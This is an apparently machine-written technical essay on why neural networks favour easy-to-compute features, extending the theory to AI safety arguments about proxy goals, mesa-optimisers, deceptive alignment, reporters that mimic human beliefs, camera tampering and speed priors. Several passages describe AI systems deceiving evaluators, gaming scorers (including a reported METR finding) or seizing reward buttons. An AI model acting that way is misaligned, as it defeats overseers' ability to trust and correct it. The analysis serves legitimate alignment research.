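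f = w₁ · 8y + w₂ · y

and training starts with both weights at zero. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the number that the weight multiplies, so every step changes w₁ eight times as much as w₂. At any point in training, the weights are therefore 8c and c for some number c. The larger feature contributes 8 × 8c = 64c to the output and the smaller one contributes c, so the model takes 64/65 of its output, or 98.5%, from the larger feature. The factor of 8 counts twice, once in the gradient and once in the output.

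On a conflict test with the input (8, −1), the model outputs 64c − c = 63c, so it always follows the larger feature. This holds for both squared loss and cross-entropy, however long training lasts.

In the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, linear networks relied on a strongly amplified feature only about as much as an ideal classifier would. The difference comes from the data. In the two-weight model, infinitely many pairs of weights classify every example correctly, including a pair that ignores the larger feature. The starting point and the scale of the features determine which pair gradient descent reaches. Hermann and colleagues used noisy features that were at most 90% predictive, so some errors were unavoidable and only one combination of the features gave the lowest loss. Gradient descent reaches that combination from any starting point if it has enough time. Making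 a feature eight times as large divides its best weight by eight, so its contribution to the output stays the same.

Gradient descent may take a long time to reach the best model. Suppose the larger feature is still 8 times as large as the smaller one, but is wrong for a random 2% of examples, while the smaller one is always right. Under squared loss, the best linear model ignores the larger feature completely. Gradient descent fits the larger feature first, then shifts to the smaller one about 840 times more slowly. If training stops soon after the first phase, the model relies almost entirely on the less predictive feature.

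Hermann and colleagues also proved a result about how the shape of the function learned by a wide two-layer network changes when one feature becomes slightly larger or smaller. In a linear network, the shape does not change, because the kernel has only one pattern with a non-zero eigenvalue, and rescaling a feature can only make that pattern stronger or weaker. This is compatible with the two-weight model, since the theorem does not cover how a linear network divides its output between features.

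In a network with ReLU units there are two such patterns, and their balance can change. The network is then more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the feature's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity. When two features are equally predictive, the more amplified one always has the advantage. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04, so a feature that is 85% predictive gains the advantage once its amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the other.

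The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that examples of the same class lie close together. Lim and colleagues call this last assumption risky because real data are widely scattered.

### Once one feature works, little gradient remains

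Learning colour first does harm if the network then fails to learn object type just as well, and *gradient starvation* is one reason it may fail. If a network gives probability p to the correct label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to its output is proportional to 1 − p. This gradient is 50 times as large for an example with p = 0.5 as for one with p = 0.99.

In the fruit example, an untrained network gives the correct label a probability p of about 0.5 for every photograph. Adding up 1 − p over the 10,000 photographs gives a total pull of about 5,000 towards using object type. After the network has learned colour, the red apples contribute almost nothing. The 5,000 limes contribute about 0.04 each and the 200 green apples about 0.96 each, or about 192 per group. The total is now about 385, a thirteenth of its initial value. Without any green apples, it would keep shrinking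 towards zero.

The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where it describes frequent features that slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

where s_i is the strength of feature i in the kernel and z_j* is the network's response to feature j at the end of training. In other words, making one feature stronger reduces the network's final use of the other. They proved that this happens in wide networks trained with cross-entropy and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), when there are two classes and two features of unequal strength that partly share the same examples. The effect is therefore more than a delay.

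A small change in the data can make a network ignore a feature it would otherwise use. In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points that formed interlocking crescents on a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common regularisation methods did not bring the curved boundary back.

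Pezeshki and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label. When they reversed the relation between colour and label at test time, accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale images. This comparison is weak evidence for starvation, because any good predictor would have used colour. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so digit shape predicted the label only 75% of the time, while colour matched it 80% or 90% of the time.

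With a modified loss that penalises large outputs, accuracy rose to 68.4%, although the network still learned colour. On images that contained only colour, both networks followed it equally often, but the one trained with the modified loss was much less confident. Under the standard loss, the network failed to learn the digits because colour alone made it very confident, not because learning colour made the digits impossible to learn.

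The paper illustrates this with a book of chess games in which a red arrow marks every best move. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so it has no error left to learn chess from.

Starvation also fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that networks learned an easy and a hard feature perfectly when each had its own output. Each output had its own errors, so learning the easy feature did not remove the gradient for the hard one. Starvation fits less well with the experiment in which Shah and colleagues made the simple coordinate uninformative for 10% of the examples. Those examples should have kept providing a strong gradient towards the more complex coordinates, yet the networks did not learn those coordinates.

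### Large margins and memorised exceptions

The *margin* of an example is the output multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, even after every answer is right. Late in training, most of the remaining loss comes from the examples with the smallest margins, and gradient descent keeps raising those margins.

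If a linear model can classify every training example correctly, its weights in the long run approach the direction of the *maximum-margin solution*, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The length of a weight vector is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Large features have an advantage because they produce a large margin with a small weight. In the two-weight model, the maximum-margin solution also takes 64/65 of its output from the larger feature.

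In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that the same tendency can favour a less predictive feature. In their data, one input equalled the label exactly. A second input, the shortcut, matched the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large. The other 298 inputs were random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, and it classified all of them correctly with a loss of about 10⁻⁹. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, the model got fewer than 40% of the examples right, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. A model that used only the exact feature would have made no errors.

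The model used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the exceptions from their noise. A simplified case shows why this can take smaller weights. Suppose there are 1,000 noise inputs and 1,000 examples, and the shortcut is wrong on only one example.

- Using only the exact feature takes a weight of 1.
- Using only the shortcut takes a weight of 0.1, because it is ten times as large, but this gives the exception a margin of −1.
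- To raise the exception's margin by 2, the model can add weights that match its particular noise. That noise has a length of about √1,000, or 32, so the added weights need a length of only 2/32, or about 0.06.

Using the shortcut and memorising the exception together requires a weight vector of length about 0.12. The added weights also shift the other examples' margins slightly, and correcting for this raises the length to about 0.15. The maximum-margin solution therefore relies mainly on the shortcut, even though the exact feature is always right.

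Puli and colleagues proved more generally that, with high probability, the linear model depends more on the shortcut than on the exact feature if the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the examples, there are enough noise inputs relative to the number of exceptions, and the shortcut is large enough. The result does not require more parameters than examples. It also offers an explanation for why the networks of Shah and colleagues were more accurate than the simple coordinate allowed on training data, but not on new data.

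For the same data, Puli and colleagues proved that a model with fewer parameters than examples uses only the exact feature if every example has the same margin. They concluded that the pursuit of large margins causes the problem, but Lim and colleagues disagree that it is the only cause. In their clustered data, a strong penalty on large outputs makes the model converge to the squared-loss solution, which still depends heavily on the shortcut. Both results can be correct because their data differ. In Puli and colleagues' data, one feature equals the label exactly, so equal margins are possible. Lim and colleagues' examples are scattered within each cluster, so no choice of weights gives them all the same margin.

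*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves the strongest theorem about nonlinear networks. The theorem applies to data in which a single threshold on one coordinate separates the classes, but no single threshold on any other coordinate does. Each of one or more other coordinates also determines the label, but only through a nonlinear rule. Within each class, the coordinates vary independently. The network is infinitely wide, with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and is trained with cross-entropy from initial weights that allow it to learn new features. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, every unit ends up depending only on the coordinate where a single threshold separates the classes.

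This is close to a proof that the simplest feature excludes all others, but the theorem also assumes a larger gap between the classes on the simple coordinate. It requires the two classes to be at least 2 units apart there, while on each of the other coordinates they come within 1 unit of each other. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of simplicity from the effect of the larger gap.

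Morwani and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in real photographs. They took the 2,048 values that a pretrained ResNet-50 computes for each image and trained a small network on them to separate two types of object, which it did with 93.1% accuracy. They then kept one direction in the space of 2,048 values and replaced everything else with values from another photograph, and accuracy was still 89.9%. When they replaced only that one direction, accuracy fell to 49.5%, about chance. A new network trained without that direction still reached high accuracy, so the first network had left a lot of useful information unused.

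Pezeshki and colleagues point out that these theorems concern margins in the space of a network's internal values. A network can have a large margin in this sense and still not tolerate changes to its input. In their experiment with the crescents, the boundary passed very close to the data points.

### The shortest description of the labels

None of the mechanisms so far predicts how much data a network needs before it switches from an easy feature to a more predictive one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make such predictions by treating training as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the model itself and the corrections needed where its predictions are imperfect. For N training examples, the theory predicts that the network will learn the model p that minimises

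L(p) + N · E[D_KL(p* ‖ p)]

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. The second term is the average number of bits wasted per label by using the model's probabilities p instead of the true probabilities p*. The length of the model's description is fixed, while the total number of wasted bits grows with every example.

The colour rule has an average loss of about 0.085 on the fruit photographs, or about 0.122 extra bits per photograph after dividing by ln 2. An object-type rule needs no extra bits per photograph but takes longer to describe. Nobody knows how much longer, so suppose it takes 2,000 more bits. For N photographs, the object-type rule then needs fewer bits in total once 0.122 × N exceeds 2,000, which happens after about 16,400 photographs.

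| Photographs | Bits wasted by the colour rule | Extra bits for the object-type rule | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 122 | 2,000 | Colour |
| 10,000 | 1,220 | 2,000 | Colour |
| 16,400 | 2,000 | 2,000 | About equal |
| 50,000 | 6,100 | 2,000 | Object type |

The mix of photographs matters as much as the number. If half of the apples were green, as in the shop, the colour rule would waste about 0.69 bits per photograph, and the object-type rule would use fewer bits in total after about 2,900 photographs. With no green apples, it would never use fewer.

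To estimate L(p) for one feature, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the other features and measured a description length. Their method was similar to that of Lovering and colleagues, but they counted only the excess loss before performance levelled off. The measure therefore depends on the learner. A very short program can compute the parity of 20 hidden bits, but L(p) would be enormous for a network that cannot learn the parity from any feasible amount of data.

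They tested the predictions by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. In one version, the digit's shape always gave the right label and its colour gave it 75% of the time. Small fully connected networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on shape when they had many. The theory predicted how many examples the networks would need to switch to shape, and as expected, they needed fewer when colour was less reliable.

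The other version tested an upper limit. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so digit shape was only 85% predictive. They also added a watermark, a column of black and white pixels drawn from one of two sets of 50 random patterns. The set a watermark came from determined how colour related to the label, so the two together predicted the label perfectly. To use them, a network had to memorise 100 arbitrary patterns, which would be useless on images with new watermarks. With a moderate amount of data, networks relied on digit shape. With more data, they switched to the watermarks and became less reliable on images where the watermarks were uninformative. Larger sets of patterns delayed the switch.

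The amount of useful training data could have an upper limit in the fruit example too. Suppose the labels come from the shelf where each photograph was taken, and a random 1% of the fruit is on the wrong shelf. A perfect object-type rule then needs about 0.08 more bits per photograph to encode the labels than a rule that identifies the shelf from small details in the background. If the shelf rule itself takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it gives a shorter total description after about 124,000 photographs. Beyond that point, the theory predicts that more data will make the network worse at recognising misplaced fruit.

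Across all the settings tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This match is impressive because the researchers estimated each feature's complexity separately, before the features had to compete. However, the networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, using a mixture of features near each switching point. The theory doesn't account for these mixtures because it compares only models that rely on separate features. The method also requires training many networks from scratch, which limited the test to small networks and simple images.

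### Which explanations combine and which compete

Faster learning, gradient starvation and large margins are successive stages of one process. In the fruit example, the network learns colour first because colour contributes more to the gradient. The red apples and most of the limes then contribute little gradient. Finally, the network has to raise the margins of the 200 green apples, and it may do this by memorising them. All three stages are needed, because faster learning alone would only delay the learning of object type, and gradient starvation alone does not determine which feature the network learns first.

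The counting argument is an alternative explanation because it does not depend on the path of training. Suppose we draw the weights in the two-weight model at random from the same bell curve and keep only the pairs that classify the training data correctly. About 92% of those pairs follow the larger feature on a conflict test, whereas gradient descent from zero always follows it. Both explanations predict a preference for the larger feature, so recording only which feature a network prefers is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

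Random variation in training may distinguish these explanations better. Smaller batches make each gradient step noisier. If this noise mainly helped training explore the parameter space, it should favour the functions that fill most of that space, which in Scimeca and colleagues' images are the ones that use colour. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports that smaller batches instead reduced networks' reliance on colour in images of coloured digits, while adding noise to the images increased it. The networks learned colour early and digit shape later.

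Li and colleagues also developed a theory in which training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut and training on small batches favours the intended feature. The theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, which is a large part of what needs explaining. The experiment is still a problem for a simple version of the counting argument.

The description-length and large-margin explanations are more alike than their formulas look. Both compare what the better feature requires with what the shortcut plus its exceptions requires, measured in bits for description length and in the size of the weights for margins. Both also imply that more data can help. Puli and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the model prefers the shortcut only if the number of noise inputs grows with the number of exceptions. If the number of noise inputs stays fixed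 while the dataset grows, there are eventually too many exceptions for the guarantee to hold.

Unlike description length, speed and starvation don't depend on the amount of data. Doubling the number of photographs without changing the mix leaves the average gradient the same, so these two mechanisms alone predict the same feature after the same number of steps. The switches that Marty and colleagues observed therefore seem to support description length. But they trained each network until its performance stopped improving, and a pass through a larger dataset takes more steps, so the networks with more data probably also trained for longer. Paren's perceptrons learned longer parities from more examples in the same number of steps, which suggests that data matters independently of training time, though no easier feature was competing with those parities. Repeating the coloured-digit experiment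 with a fixed number of steps would separate the effects of more data and longer training on each switch.

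## The argument from cheap features to failed proxy objectives

Some AI safety researchers use the preference for easy-to-compute features to explain how a system could do well in training and then pursue something its designers did not want. If we call a feature cheap when it takes little computation, the argument has four premises:

1. During training, the signal barely separates the intended feature from a proxy feature.
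2. The proxy feature is cheaper than the intended one.
3. The learner prefers cheaper features.
4. Deployment, or the system's own optimisation, separates the two features.

The system's behaviour will therefore follow the proxy when the proxy and the intended feature no longer coincide. In the fruit example, only 200 of the 10,000 photographs distinguish colour from object type. Colour takes less computation, and small networks trained from scratch tend to rely on such features, so the difference matters in a shop with many green apples.

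The conclusion depends on every premise. If half the apples in the training photographs were green, colour would predict the labels much less well, and the loss would push the classifier much harder towards using object type. Relying on colour would do no harm if the classifier were only ever given red apples.

The argument also has to use "cheap" in the same sense throughout. Joe Carlsmith, who has written a long report on whether AI systems might scheme against their developers, complains that such arguments are often vague about what simplicity is and in what sense training selects for it. The parity of 20 hidden bits, for example, is easy to describe but extremely hard to learn. So it isn't enough to argue that a proxy goal has a short description and then cite experiments on which features networks learn first. The distinction hardly matters for colour and object type, because all the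 measures of simplicity agree. For the goals of an AI agent, researchers mostly argue about whether a goal is "cheap" without measuring it.

### Proxy goals in systems that plan

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, applied this reasoning to systems that plan. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through parameter settings. If gradient descent produces a network that is also an optimiser, they call that network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. Programmers choose the loss or reward, which the paper calls the base objective, but nobody writes the mesa-objective.

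The paper summarises the relationship between the two objectives as

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π for a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The network picks the policy that does best on its mesa-objective, and training picks the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective. Training therefore scores only behaviour, so two networks that behave identically get the same score whatever their mesa-objectives are.

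Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will earn the same reward during training. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, they will go to different places.

Hubinger and colleagues use the term *proxy alignment* for cases where the mesa-objective is a proxy that correlates with the base objective in training. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot's objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It cleans well until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. Another robot's objective is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner, and it cleans well until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil instead.

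Training can produce a proxy goal even when the base objective would do at least as well, and one reason the paper gives is that the proxy can take less time to compute. Human evolution is its analogy. Evolution selects organisms for passing on their genes, but people care directly about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation, because evolution has in effect already done it, and can spend the effort on planning instead. A good proxy saves more computation in more complex environments.

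Description length also favors proxy objectives. Pain and food are closely tied to the senses, so a brain needs little built-in information to detect them. Early humans could not observe DNA or see how their actions affected its spread, so a goal of spreading their genes would have required an inborn model of both. The paper also argues that some wrong objectives are likely to be shorter to describe than the right ones, because many more wrong objectives fit the training data.

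Hubinger and colleagues also expect a system to become good at pursuing proxies first and perhaps better aligned later, much as an image network learns colour before shape. Their reason is that to pursue a proxy, a system has to model how its actions affect the proxy. If it can affect the base objective only through the proxy, pursuing the base objective also requires a model of how the proxy affects the base objective, and this second model is no use until the first one works.

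They describe the comparison with evolution as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to stand up to intense scrutiny. It is weaker here because evolution has to specify a brain through DNA, which favors a compact design, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly. Early humans also had no data about genes, while a model trained on human writing gets a great deal of data about what people want.

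It can also be hard to tell how well a training signal separates two goals. In another of the paper's examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends on the lamp. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press the button will both press it as often as they can. The data contain evidence that the reward comes from the lamp, because the reward is delayed. But training cannot favor one agent over the other on that evidence, because they act identically.

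*The Inner Alignment Problem* (evhub, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a forum version of this argument by the same researchers, supposes that training reaches shorter objectives more easily. If so, ruling out every shorter competitor gets exponentially harder as the base objective gets longer. The number of possible competitors grows from about a million descriptions shorter than 20 bits to about a billion shorter than 30.

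However, the number of competitors is a poor guide to how much data is needed to exclude them. Fifty random examples were enough in the parity problem, where every wrong answer differs from the right one about half the time. The competitors that are hard to exclude differ from the base objective only in unusual situations, as colour and object type differ only for green apples. Random training data may contain few such situations or none.

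### Goodhart's law

The premise that optimisation can make a proxy diverge from a goal is a version of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone relies on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

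The mildest form is *regressional*. Suppose the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, and the goal and the noise vary by the same amount around zero. Choosing an option with a high proxy score then also selects for high noise, so an option that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected value of only 2 on the goal. A higher score still means a better expected outcome.

*Extremal* failures can be much worse. They occur when optimisation pushes the proxy to values far outside the range in which anyone observed its relationship with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant note that one cause is a model that is too simple, such as one that omits a term because the term is small in the available data. Suppose the true goal is

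G = x − 0.01x³

and all the training data have x between 0 and 1. The proxy M = x is never wrong by more than 0.01 on those data, and it takes fewer operations to compute. An optimiser that keeps increasing x does well at first. The goal peaks at about 3.8, when x is about 5.8, then falls back to 0 when x is 10. When x is 20, the goal is −60 and the proxy is 20.

This variant is most closely linked to easy-to-compute features. A learner that drops the cubic term saves computation and performs almost as well in training, but the optimiser then moves to the region where the missing term matters.

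In a *causal* failure, an action changes the proxy without the usual change in the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering the records, but the students learn nothing more. An *adversarial* failure involves someone else with different aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

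A system can cause such a failure by itself only if it can change its own inputs. The fruit classifier cannot change its photographs, so its colour rule fails only if something else changes them. A robot that is rewarded for bringing apples and identifies them by colour could paint limes red. The same proxy feature is therefore more dangerous in a system that can act, and the danger grows as the system gets better at finding such actions.

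Most of these failures do not depend on easy-to-compute features. Noise, altered grades and bred cobras would cause problems even if the learner computed the designer's chosen measure perfectly. Goodhart's law therefore supports the claim that a proxy stops tracking the goal when it is optimized hard, but it is not a reason to expect a learner to adopt a proxy that the designer did not choose.

### When the intended concept is already cheap

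One objection to the argument is that the intended concept may be easy to compute. For example, some networks trained without object labels to generate realistic images contain a unit or a simple combination of units that appears to correspond to trees.

One proposed explanation is that the concept "tree" is a natural way to summarise the world. An oak's height and general shape affect things on the far side of a field, but the exact positions of its cells don't, because random disturbances along the way drown out their effects. A network with limited capacity can therefore predict distant things more efficiently if it computes the summary and ignores the rest. On this view, many different networks will compute the concept for their own tasks, and a later task can then use it with little extra work. In the hypothetical pretrained network for fruit, for example, object type was as easy to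 read as colour.

People who find this argument persuasive sometimes extend it to human values. They argue that a system that predicts human behaviour well would have to represent what people want, so a goal could refer to that representation with little extra computation.

Sceptics reply that the supposed tree unit may just detect green things. Defenders point out that the generator was trained against a second network, which was trained to distinguish generated pictures from real photographs and could easily have caught a generator that treated trees as green blobs. This is good evidence that the generator represents trees somewhere, but weaker evidence that one particular unit does, and the objection depends on the concept being easy to read. A conflict test would help. If switching off the unit removed bare winter trees from the generated pictures but left green lawns alone, the sceptics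 would probably be wrong about that unit.

Even a natural concept has borderline cases. Two networks might agree about oaks but disagree about saplings, logs and plastic Christmas trees. This matters little for describing photographs, but an optimiser that searches for whatever scores highest as a "tree" is likely to select an odd case.

The objection does weaken the analogy with evolution. As a rough test, a concept is natural if people can learn it from a few examples without a formal definition. They can learn what a tree is this way, and arguably what kindness or honesty is, but they often misunderstand evolutionary fitness until someone defines it. So evolution's failure to produce creatures that care about fitness may tell us little about whether training can produce a system that cares about honesty.

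The same point is central to a dispute about *deceptive alignment*. A deceptively aligned system behaves well in training only because doing so helps it pursue some other goal later. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger, writing as evhub, argues that a preference for short descriptions favours such systems, because almost any long-term goal can motivate this behaviour and some of those goals are very simple. In a comment on the essay, Robert Kirk objects that a deceptive system also has to represent the training objective in order to plan to satisfy it, and that an aligned system could simply refer to that same representation.

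If a system represents a million concepts, specifying any one of them takes about 20 bits, so a preference for short descriptions would favour neither the right goal nor the wrong one. Hubinger also warns that a reference can pick out a similar concept, such as whatever a particular person says instead of what the designers intended. If both take 20 bits, only the training signal can separate them.

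This limits the natural-concept objection generally. A system that understands people well enough to represent their values will probably also represent what they say about their values and how they fill in rating forms. Pretraining can make the intended concept easy to compute, but it does the same for many alternatives, and one that matches how people fill in the forms will predict the ratings better than the intended concept.

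### Proxies that cost more than the intended feature

Some proxies seem to require more computation than the intended feature. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system has a predictor, which takes a planned series of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. It also has a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal values to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on questions they can confidently answer themselves.

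The designers want a *direct translator*, which reads the true answer from the predictor's representation of the vault. Training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

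The human simulator seems to need more computation than the direct translator. It needs a model of how people think about the vault, and it has to run that model to answer even one question. The direct translator only has to look up what the predictor has already computed. If networks always used the easiest-to-compute feature that fits the data, this would be a reason for optimism.

Errors in the labels can lead a network to learn the human simulator even when the direct translator is simpler. As Christiano and colleagues point out, a human simulator reproduces the mistakes of the people who provide the answers, and so gets a lower loss. Suppose these people are wrong about 0.5% of the questions, in a way that looks random to the direct translator but that the human simulator predicts perfectly. The direct translator then needs about 0.045 more bits per question than the human simulator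 to encode the labels. If the human simulator takes a million more bits to describe, the description-length theory of Marty and colleagues predicts that a network will switch to it after about 22 million questions. The figures are invented, but in this situation more data favours the more complex proxy.

The direct translator can also take more computation than the human simulator. The human simulator only has to model human thinking, which doesn't grow as the predictor becomes more sophisticated. The direct translator has to connect human concepts to whatever the predictor represents. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, the translator has to combine a great many values to find out whether a diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10¹³ variables, for which simulating a person might well take less computation than translating directly.

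Tampering with a camera appears to be another hard-to-compute proxy. *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* describes a robot that must pile up stones while cameras record it. The robot can succeed by moving stones around, which involves slow and easily understood changes. Faking the video would require controlling things that are much harder to understand and influence. The essay proposes restricting the robot to easily understood changes so that it cannot cheat.

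That ordering may not last as the system becomes more capable. In *Environmental goals*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, a person presses a reward button whenever an apricot appears on a plate. At first, the agent can get the reward only by putting an apricot there. Once it can do more, it may find it easier to make a convincing fake or take control of the button. The article outlines a toy version in which the agent is limited during early training to a range of actions where the reward always matches the goal. When the limit is lifted, other actions produce the reward more often, and current training methods would probably teach the agent to switch to them.

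These cases involve different kinds of difficulty. Checking whether the camera image shows a pile of stones takes little computation, probably less than working out whether a real pile exists behind the image. Producing a false image is harder. An agent could therefore have the easy-to-compute goal from the start and pile real stones for as long as that is the easiest way to achieve it. The argument from cheap features applies to this agent, even though tampering is hard. It applies less easily to the human simulator, which has to do extra computation just to evaluate its proxy.

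In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that OpenAI agents had put great effort into learning how an automated scorer would grade them. That proxy is far harder to compute than any simple feature of the task.

### Penalties on running time

If a bad strategy takes more computation than a good one, penalising computation is a natural response. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* applies this argument to deceptive systems, which need time to check whether they are still in training and to plan how to appear well behaved. A training process with a *speed prior* favours the program that computes least among those that perform equally well.

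The essay argues for penalising average computation instead of setting a maximum. Suppose the hardest task takes 1,000 steps and most tasks take 200. A limit of 1,000 steps leaves 800 spare steps on most tasks, which a system could use for scheming. A penalty on the average creates pressure during training to remove them.

An ordinary network performs the same number of operations on every input, whatever function it computes, so penalising computation has no effect unless the design changes. One option is to attach outputs to the intermediate layers and reward the network for producing the answer at an earlier layer. Another is to run a small network repeatedly on the same problem and penalise the number of runs. However, *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* says it is unclear how well the theory, which concerns abstract models of computation, applies to neural networks.

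Christiano and colleagues considered a running-time penalty in the vault example. They hoped the direct translator could reuse the predictor's work, while the human simulator would have to simulate a person's reasoning about the evidence. The direct translator has this advantage only if the training questions require difficult reasoning, because simulating a person is easy when the questions are easy for people. Some very hard questions do not help either, because both reporters may fail on them, as with a question about an encrypted message.

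They also found a case in which the penalty favours the wrong answer. A thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, a person watching is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it really is safe isn't settled until the thief decides. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly can save computation by answering according to what the person will believe.

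The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a further problem with several of the proposals it reviewed from other researchers. When the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, so is a reporter that treats the predictor's internal values as random numbers and uses them to pick a story consistent with the video.

A strong running-time penalty can also damage ordinary performance. If a few pixel values are enough to tell the 10,000 fruit photographs apart, a program could identify any of them with about 14 yes-or-no comparisons and then look up its label, which is far faster than computing the average colour. It would label every training photograph correctly but be useless on new ones. Checking programs on held-out photographs is a limited safeguard because, as a comment on *Deception?!* points out, the programs that pass are likely to be much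 the same as those that fail, plus the few extra entries needed to pass. A related reason to expect speed priors to be uncompetitive, given in Hubinger's 2022 essay, is that the functions that generalise best are simple, and simple functions are not always fast.

For proxy objectives, the penalty's most important weakness is that it favours whichever feature is easier to compute. It would push a reporter away from simulating human beliefs, which takes a lot of computation, but it would also push the fruit classifier towards colour. Hubinger and colleagues call a penalty on running time a "double-edged sword" for this reason. It may make a network less likely to become an optimiser, because searching through plans takes time, but an optimiser that does emerge is more likely to have a proxy goal. In a comment on the paper's forum version, Rohin Shah suggests that the same trade-off holds for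 most properties of training that favour rules of thumb, and Hubinger agrees that it generally does, with exceptions.

A designer therefore has to know which feature takes more computation before deciding whether to use the penalty. This is hardest to know when nobody understands the system's internal representation.

### Capabilities a model already has

Ajeya Cotra doubts that gradient descent would pass over a useful capability in favour of something that seems more natural. In the *Appendices* to an essay on AI takeover, Cotra (2022) discusses a powerful model that could earn more reward by predicting what its evaluators will approve of, and sometimes misleading them, than by being straightforwardly honest. Optimists expect the model to learn honesty anyway. Cotra replies that this amounts to claiming gradient descent is consistently suboptimal in a particular way, and asks for evidence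 that anyone can predict such failures.

In the proposed test, researchers first show that a pretrained model recognises red, for example by checking that it correctly predicts the colour of stop signs and strawberries. They then choose a training procedure that should encourage the model to use this ability, such as a reward for approaching red objects. Before running it, they predict a specific different behaviour, such as approaching purple objects because these are more natural for gradient descent. Cotra would change her mind if researchers made many successful predictions of this kind in different areas.

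Some of the experiments on competing features come close to testing Cotra's case, in which the model already has the more accurate feature. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the simplest coordinate even when others were more accurate, as we would expect if training favors simple features. But those networks started from random weights, so they would have had to learn the more accurate feature during training.

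A better candidate is the pretrained network that relied on the background when it classified birds. ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so the network had probably learned something useful about birds before it began the task. But Cotra's test would require establishing in advance that the network could tell waterbirds from land birds against any background, and the experiment did not do this.

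The difference in reward is also much clearer in Cotra's example. Approaching a purple object earns nothing, so the model loses reward with every mistake. In the bird photographs, following the background was only occasionally a mistake. The argument from cheap features claims only that models favor the easier-to-compute feature when two features earn nearly the same reward. A model that approached red objects whenever only they were rewarded would therefore not be evidence against it. Cotra's doubt is a serious problem for anyone who expects a preference for natural concepts to outweigh a large and regular difference in reward.

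Cotra's account of exploration suggests that a model could learn to exploit its evaluators' mistakes even if it learned to be helpful long before it could predict them. If the model ever tries a trick that earns extra reward, the next update strengthens whatever led it to try. This counts against the optimistic view that, by the time the model can predict those mistakes, the remaining gradient might be too small to change its behaviour. How often such updates happen depends on how often the evaluators make exploitable mistakes, which is a fact about the training signal.

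If Cotra is right, capable models will be less prone to the fruit classifier's mistake, because a model that already recognises apples will use that ability when doing so is rewarded. They will also be more likely to use their understanding of evaluators when that is rewarded. Proxy failures would continue, but the reward would cause them, and how easy a feature is to compute would matter little.

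### Which failures cheapness explains

| Failure | Is the proxy cheaper? | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Using colour to identify fruit | Yes, from raw pixels | Preference for cheap features |
| Seeking red things instead of doors | Probably | Preference for cheap features, or chance if the costs are similar |
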